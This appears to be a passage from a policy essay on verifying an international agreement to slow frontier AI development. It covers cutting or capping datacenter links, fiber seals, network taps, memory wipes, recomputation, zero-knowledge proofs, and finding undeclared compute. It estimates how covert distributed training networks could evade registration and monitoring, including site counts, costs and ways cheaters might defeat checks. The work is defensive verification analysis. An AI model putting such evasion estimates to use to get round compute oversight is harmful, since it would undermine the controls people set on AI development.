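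A model might invent a better way to train, but someone has to train a new model with it before the next round of research improves, and a cut can affect that step. After a cut between sites, one large site can still train the new model, perhaps more slowly than all the sites together. A cap on every rack would slow this cycle of research and training much more, because the new method could be used only in small models, or in whatever RL and fine-tuning could add to existing ones. Human and AI researchers would keep finding improvements that they couldn't use at full scale until the cap was lifted.

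The slowdown from limiting communication between datacenters might not last. Today's training needs a lot of communication, but Clymer sees no fundamental reason why it always must, and thinks powerful AI systems might discover methods that need much less. On that view, a cap is most useful before AI can do most AI research, and each month of well-equipped research makes the estimated slowdown less reliable. Clymer also thinks communication limits might still cause a major slowdown after AI reaches that point, because nobody knows how much of learning can happen in isolation.

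A reader of the essay proposed two cruder measures, banning new releases and inspecting companies' internal documents. Clymer agreed that both were valid but preferred checks that hardware could enforce. Inspecting documents would reveal research plans that limits on network links can't affect. Banning releases would do less, because a company could keep using its newest model internally, where it speeds up research the most.

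The table gives the likely effects on our six-site developer and its trillion-weight model. The middle column assumes the private links are cut but each site still has a few gigabits per second of internet bandwidth to the others. The last column assumes a cap of 10 megabytes per second on every rack, with no backend network and no added checks on computation. Brackets show the confidence in each entry.

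| Activity | Cut between sites | Cap on every rack |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining across sites | 1.4 to 2.5 times slower with DiLoCo; at most 3.3 times if the developer uses only its largest site (medium) | Ordinary methods stop (high); low-communication training perhaps tens of times slower (low) |
| Pretraining at one site | No effect (high) | Ordinary methods stop (high); low-communication training perhaps tens of times slower (low) |
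| RL that changes all the weights | Little effect (medium) | Much slower with current methods (medium); unclear with new ones (low) |
| RL or fine-tuning with LoRA | No effect at one site (high); little effect across sites (medium) | Probably little effect (low) |
| Experiments that fit in one rack | No effect (high) | Little effect (high) |
| Experiments that need many racks | No effect if they fit in one site (high) | Much slower (medium) |
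| Algorithm design by people and AI models | No effect (high) | Little direct effect (high); fewer full-size tests of new ideas (medium) |

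## Checking that the links are cut and stay cut

All the slowdowns estimated so far assume that the links stay cut and that nobody trains a frontier model somewhere else. Companies that trust each other might settle for a signed statement. Rival governments wouldn't, and they would need evidence for four separate claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has declared every link | Inspectors trace the fibers that leave each building and compare them with carriers' records | Somebody could add a link later |
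| Cut links carry nothing, and the others stay under their caps | Empty ports, seals and cameras for cut links; counters and network taps for the rest | Counters prove little if the operator runs them |
| The sites have no other fast path to each other | Checks of the building's perimeter and taps on its internet connection | Every site needs the internet to serve users |
| No large undeclared site is in use | Chip records, power data, inspections and whistleblowers | Inspectors need access to a whole country |

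Good evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, perfect seals on every datacenter network port in Ohio can't rule out an undeclared datacenter in Nevada.

### Inspecting the fibers

Fibers usually enter a datacenter through a few rooms, so inspectors would start there. At one site, the work might go like this:

1. Inspectors walk around the building and make their own count of the fibers, to check the list drawn up before the cut.
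2. They check that no light arrives on the fibers that should be dead. A standard tester can also send a pulse down a fiber and time the reflection, which shows how far away the fiber ends.
3. They put numbered seals on the empty ports and aim cameras at them.
4. They return without notice and repeat the checks.

The seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats seals as a useful layer that a capable government might defeat, and assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards also watch the equipment. The guards would record who enters and which devices they touch. People can also carry data between sites on physical drives, so the guards need to check what goes in and out.

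A missing cable is much easier to check than a software limit. An inspector can see an empty port without access to the operator's software, and nobody can reconnect it without entering a filmed room. A router looks the same whatever its software limit is set to. If the operator also reports the traffic, as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitoring prototype, the verifier is relying on the party it is supposed to check.

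### Counting the traffic that remains

Some links have to stay in use, including each site's internet connection and probably a link to a central database. The verifier can put a traffic counter on each one to add up the bytes that pass in each direction.

A meter on a cut link should read zero, but normal traffic on an internet connection is large and hard to predict. Cankaya estimates that 256 Nvidia H100 chips could produce about 385,000 tokens per second. In a common format for streaming answers, each token is sent with labels and codes that bring it to about 250 bytes, so the group would send about 96 megabytes per second. At that rate, the largest site in the six-site example would send about 225 gigabytes per second if all its chips were serving users, more than 25 times the earlier estimate for the tokens alone. Measuring total traffic at the edge of the site is therefore even less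 useful for ruling out training.

Counters on individual racks are more informative. With the same wrapper, 72 of these chips would send about 27 megabytes per second, well above a cap of 10, so operators would have to add the wrapper on ordinary servers outside the capped racks.

Physical signals might also carry a little data without using the cables. Cankaya thinks that keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is far more realistic than eliminating them. That would be enough here, because a 1-terabyte update would take about 250 years to send at 1 kilobit per second.

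### Network taps

A counter measures how much data crosses a link, while a network tap also makes a record that the verifier can check later. In Cankaya's design, it works like this:

1. The tap receives a copy of the traffic. On optical fiber, a simple splitter can divert part of the light.
2. The tap computes a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the data can recompute, but that doesn't reveal the data.
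3. Both parties store the hashes. Only the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into an isolated computer inside its own datacenter.
5. That computer checks that the data matches the hashes and that the declared work explains it. It releases only an agreed result, such as a pass.

The operator can check that the tap sends out nothing else by reading its output through a second splitter and recomputing the hashes. Two governments could therefore use the same tap without agreeing on a chip that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a similar cross-check between mutually untrusted processors.

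Taps at the edge of a datacenter are cheap. Cankaya estimates inference traffic at about 600 gigabits per second for 200,000 chips, then allows for 100 times as much in case other traffic is heavy. Handling that much would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. Even in this pessimistic case, the taps would add about 0.01% to the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, the Memphis datacenter.

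Traffic inside the building is far heavier. The equipment there would cost an estimated 0.3% to 0.5% of the datacenter's cost for the storage network and 0.2% to 1.5% for the optical parts of the backend network. For a datacenter as expensive as Colossus 1, the backend taps would cost $19 million to $140 million, and even then they would record only random samples. These estimates are for equipment in a system that doesn't exist yet, so the real cost could be quite different, but it would have to be many times higher to become the main obstacle.

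The basic equipment is already on sale. The German stock exchange uses 60 such devices to record its traffic, for example. But nobody has built a complete version for two rival governments, and several parts are missing:

- Inside the site, splitting the light may leave too weak a signal for the network to work. Amodo Design, the engineering firm, is testing this.
- Splitters don't work on the copper cables inside racks. Tapping those would require help from manufacturers and at least a year of preparation.
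- The taps need a companion device that removes hidden messages from permitted traffic. Researchers have built one from a reprogrammed network switch, but not in the simple, fixed hardware that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need.
- Nobody has published good measurements of what actually enters and leaves an AI datacenter.

The verification system also has to be tested by people trying to break it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one group builds verification equipment and another attacks it. One of the project's goals is to detect network traffic above an approved threshold. Lucid reasonably argues that this kind of testing is among the least developed parts of the field.

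### When random checks are enough

A verifier can't examine every record, but it doesn't need to. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the records are false, a random sample of about 3/p records has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. That means 300 checks if 1% are false, and 3,000 if 0.1% are. The total number of records hardly matters, so sampling can take little work even at a datacenter that answers billions of requests.

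Inspectors should check every port rather than a sample, because one reconnected fiber pair is enough to undo the cut. Suppose the six sites have 2,000 sealed ports and someone has reconnected one of them. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 15% chance of finding it, and that one fiber pair could carry a 1-terabyte update in a fifth of a second. Checking all 2,000 ports at one minute each would take one person about four working days.

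### Links that stay in use between distant sites

A verifier can guard the rooms at both ends of a 1,000-kilometer fiber, but not the whole route, which may pass through amplifier stations and shared exchange buildings. The route doesn't matter if the fiber is disconnected at both ends, but if it stays in use, the verifier has to know that data leaving one site arrives at the other and goes nowhere else.

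Taps at both ends of a link would help by recording hashes of the data that passes through. Every hash recorded at one end should also appear at the other, and a mismatch would show that data had been added, lost or changed along the way. The verifier would also have to check samples of the content, because matching hashes wouldn't show that the data was permitted.

Tapping all the traffic is manageable on a database link of a few gigabits per second, but not on a link like Meta's, which carries at least 16 petabits per second. At 400 gigabits per device, full coverage would take 40,000 taps at each end, or about $200 million in programmable chips alone. A fast link kept only for backups would also be expensive to monitor, so an agreement should keep as few links as possible, make them slow and remove the rest.

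### Recomputation, memory wipes and zero-knowledge proofs

Counting and recording traffic can't fully show what the chips are computing. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites work by Kimpson, Baker and Graham that distinguished training from inference by the rhythm of a datacenter's power use. Monitoring that rhythm would provide a cheap early warning. Three other checks could give stronger evidence, mainly for capped racks and links that stay in use.

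In recomputation, the verifier picks a recorded answer at random, and a separate computer runs the declared model on the same request. If the output matches the recorded answer exactly, the declared model could have produced that answer, which leaves little room for a hidden training update.

The match has to be exact, but chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya argues that a computer can reproduce the rounding if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the chips divided the model and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has shown that this works for a model with 4 billion weights, but doing it reliably for every large service would be a much bigger job.

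Of the three checks, recomputation exposes the most secrets, because the model's weights and some users' private requests have to be loaded onto a computer that the verifier partly controls. Cankaya would use three isolated computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and release a result only if all three agreed. Leaking even a few bits could matter, so the room holding these computers would need stricter security than the rest of the datacenter.

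**Memory wipes.** In a memory wipe, the operator fills a machine's entire memory with numbers that the verifier can predict, leaving no room for anything else. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first test. The verifier sends a short starting number, from which the machine computes enough further numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is enough time to look up a stored number but not to recompute it.

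Amodo ran the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured the speed on Nvidia H200 chips and estimated that wiping the working memory of one tray in a GB200 rack would take 43 minutes. Storage drives are much slower. Amodo's test drive averaged 160 megabytes per second, and at that speed wiping the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Amodo scaled this figure up from a single drive and never wiped a rack, though the figure is sometimes quoted as the time to wipe one. Writing to several drives at once or moving storage out of the racks might be much faster.

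Wipes work best together with a cap. After a wipe, a trusted server can quickly reload the approved weights, but any changes made by training must be reloaded at the capped speed. At 10 megabytes per second, reloading a complete set of changes to a trillion-weight model takes 28 hours, so a daily wipe would leave no time for training. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take only 3% of the rack's time. Small changes, like those from LoRA fine-tuning, could still be reloaded in minutes.

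This check exposes almost nothing, because the verifier sees only numbers it could have computed itself. But the operator has to simultaneously wipe all the machines that share fast links. With only the links between sites cut, the operator would have to stop a whole campus.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced a particular answer without showing anyone the weights. This would provide much the same assurance as recomputing the answer while exposing far less, though most current systems still reveal the model's design, such as its number of layers.

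The drawback is that the proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself should take roughly a third of a second, so the proof is more than 2,000 times slower. But the verifier needs to check only a sample of answers. A hundred such chips could produce 3,000 proofs in under seven hours, enough for a 95% chance of catching a false answer if one in a thousand is false.

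A frontier model is far larger. These proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips. Cankaya treats the proofs as a backup until they improve.

For a simple cut between sites, empty ports provide most of the evidence that the links are cut, and none of these three checks is essential. For capped racks, wipes seem like the best check to develop first because the operator has to reveal so little.

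### How much undeclared compute matters

Undeclared compute, meaning AI chips hidden from the verifier, is a bigger problem for strict limits than for loose ones. If an agreement cuts only the links between sites, the six-site developer still has 600,000 H100-equivalents connected at its largest site, and a few thousand hidden chips would add little. But if a cap on every rack makes training 1,000 times slower, then 0.1% of the chips, hidden and working normally, can do as much training as all the declared ones.

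The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate is that Plan A might keep the undeclared share of the world's AI computing power down to 0.1%. Friedman, in criticizing the plan, used a figure of 99% coverage, which would leave 1% undeclared.

That difference is large in practice. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 0.1% of that is 5,100. Under Parshall's assumptions about chip speed, 5,100 H100s in one place would need about six months to repeat the training computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. One percent, or 51,000, would need less than three weeks.

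A site that large would be hard to hide. By Parshall's figures, 51,000 H100s would draw about 80 megawatts, and sites above about 10 megawatts are easy to find by satellite. The website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which has a version of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, says intelligence agencies probably already know where the large datacenters are. A training run spread over many small sites would be harder to detect.

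### MIRI's registration rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, has tried to close this gap with a registration rule. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, run work together over a network, or sit in machines whose connections to each other add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. The treaty would also prohibit any training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a sixty-sixth of the estimate for GPT-5.

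MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no internet connection outside a datacenter is that fast. But low-communication training can work over much slower connections. The rule already forbade small sites from secretly training together at any speed, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this ban would be hard to enforce. So in April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit, under which a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

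The change came from a simulation by Robi Rahman, who works at MIRI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) combines published results on low-communication training to estimate what a network of small sites could do. The simulation assumes an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second at each site and up to two years of training, because if training took any longer, it would be quicker to wait for better chips and methods. It subtracts the losses from infrequent exchanges, compressed updates, large numbers of separate copies, and models too small for the amount of training.

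Under the original rule, the cheapest hidden network for 10²⁴ calculations needed two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. The cheapest for 10²⁵ needed 34 sites and $31 million, and the cheapest for 10²⁶ needed 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

Memory matters so much because each site normally holds a whole copy of the model. The new limit cuts the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. Rahman estimates that a developer would need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality, and would pay about 50% more for a run of 10²⁵ calculations. MIRI wrote in April that the cost nearly doubled, but Rahman's paper is more recent and gives its assumptions.

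Rahman concludes that hidden networks could train models that match current frontier models, which seems too strong. By the simulation's estimate, the run of 10²⁶ calculations would produce a model only as good as one trained normally with 2.1 × 10²⁵, about a third of GPT-5's total. Rahman considers this measure too pessimistic for models trained somewhat longer than usual, but the model in this run is trained about 50 times longer than is ideal for its size.

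The number of sites is also very uncertain. The simulation's main settings come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies. Parshall modified the simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and got 298 sites for a 10²⁶ run under the memory limit, far fewer than 4,706. The number of sites matters because a larger network is easier to find.

### Finding small undeclared sites

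A site with 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American homes use. That would be extraordinary for a house and unusual for an office. Parshall found that only 0.8% of the larger commercial buildings in one set of measurements used power that steadily.

Utilities have found similar loads before. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, compared the electricity entering its local lines with what customers' meters recorded to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimated that there were about 4,000 grow sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%.

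Power data won't reveal every site, so Parshall calculated how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network within two years. The United States has about 235,000 candidate locations. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would need about 131 small sites if memory weren't a constraint, and finding one would take about 2,650 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. With more pessimistic assumptions about where the sites are, these figures rise to about 6,700 and 40,000 inspections a year. For comparison, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 a year.

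These numbers assume that an inspector never misses a site. Whether 95% is high enough depends on what a cheater stands to gain. In the standard model that Parshall uses, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of getting caught > gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating is nine times the penalty, the chance of being caught has to be above 90% to deter it. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might cheat even if the chance of being caught were higher than that.

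The method also relies on honest data from the electricity grid. A government looking for private cheaters at home can reasonably rely on that data, but a government hiding its own sites may control it. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses lowering the size limit for unregistered clusters, which would make the checks more intrusive, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which a competent opponent might defeat. It also suggests giving the search to intelligence agencies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full draft of the treaty, doesn't oblige members to spy on each other, but expects the United States and China to make their own checks.

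The treaty also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Rahman compares them to the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia arranged for each other's nuclear facilities. One discovery could lead inspectors to the rest of the network.

Whistleblowers may be the cheapest source of information, particularly about private companies. Parshall estimates that each small site needs about one visit a year from a hardware technician, and electricians and building staff might also notice something odd. Rahman suggests copying the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Rewards would do much less to expose a secret government project abroad, where insiders have more to fear and no safe way to collect the money.

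Rahman rejects bandwidth caps as a defense against hidden sites, because limiting an unknown site's bandwidth would mean slowing ordinary people's internet connections. The objection doesn't apply to capping declared datacenters, where the verifier knows which links to limit.

### Warning signs and what they would justify

Most alarms will be false. Equipment fails, technicians forget to log their work, and a recomputed answer can differ because somebody recorded the wrong software version. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but that a cheater could blame a malfunction if the verifier ignored faults. The parties should therefore agree in advance what the verifier may do in response to each kind of alarm.

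| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Broken seal, with camera footage of a logged repair | Maintenance | A new seal and a check of that port |
| Broken seal and a gap in the footage | Power failure | A same-day inspection of every port in the room |
| Light on a fiber that should be dead | Carrier's test signal | Immediate disconnection at both ends, then a search for the source |
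| A fiber missing from the operator's list | Old or forgotten cable | Tracing that fiber and recounting all the others at the site |
| A few minutes of traffic above a rack's cap | Loading a model | A request for the log |
| Hours of traffic above the cap | Wrong setting | Disconnecting the rack until recorded samples explain the traffic |
| Hashes that don't match at the two ends of a link | Faulty tap | Replacing the taps and suspending the link if the mismatch continues |
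| Missing data for a hash the verifier selected | Storage failure | Treating the check as failed and selecting many more |
| A recomputed answer that doesn't match | Wrong settings on record | Repeating the test on independent computers, then an investigation |
| Power use at a declared site that resembles training | Permitted research | Recomputation of recent work and an inspection |
| Steady, unexplained power use of 25 kilowatts or more elsewhere | Cold storage, a small ordinary datacenter | A visit |
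| Chips missing from sales or shipping records | Clerical error, resale | An audit of the buyer, then a challenge inspection |
| A whistleblower's report that names a location | Grudge or misunderstanding | A challenge inspection, with protection for the informant |
| A confirmed unregistered cluster above the limit | An owner unaware of the rule | Securing the chips, then a coordinated search for connected sites |
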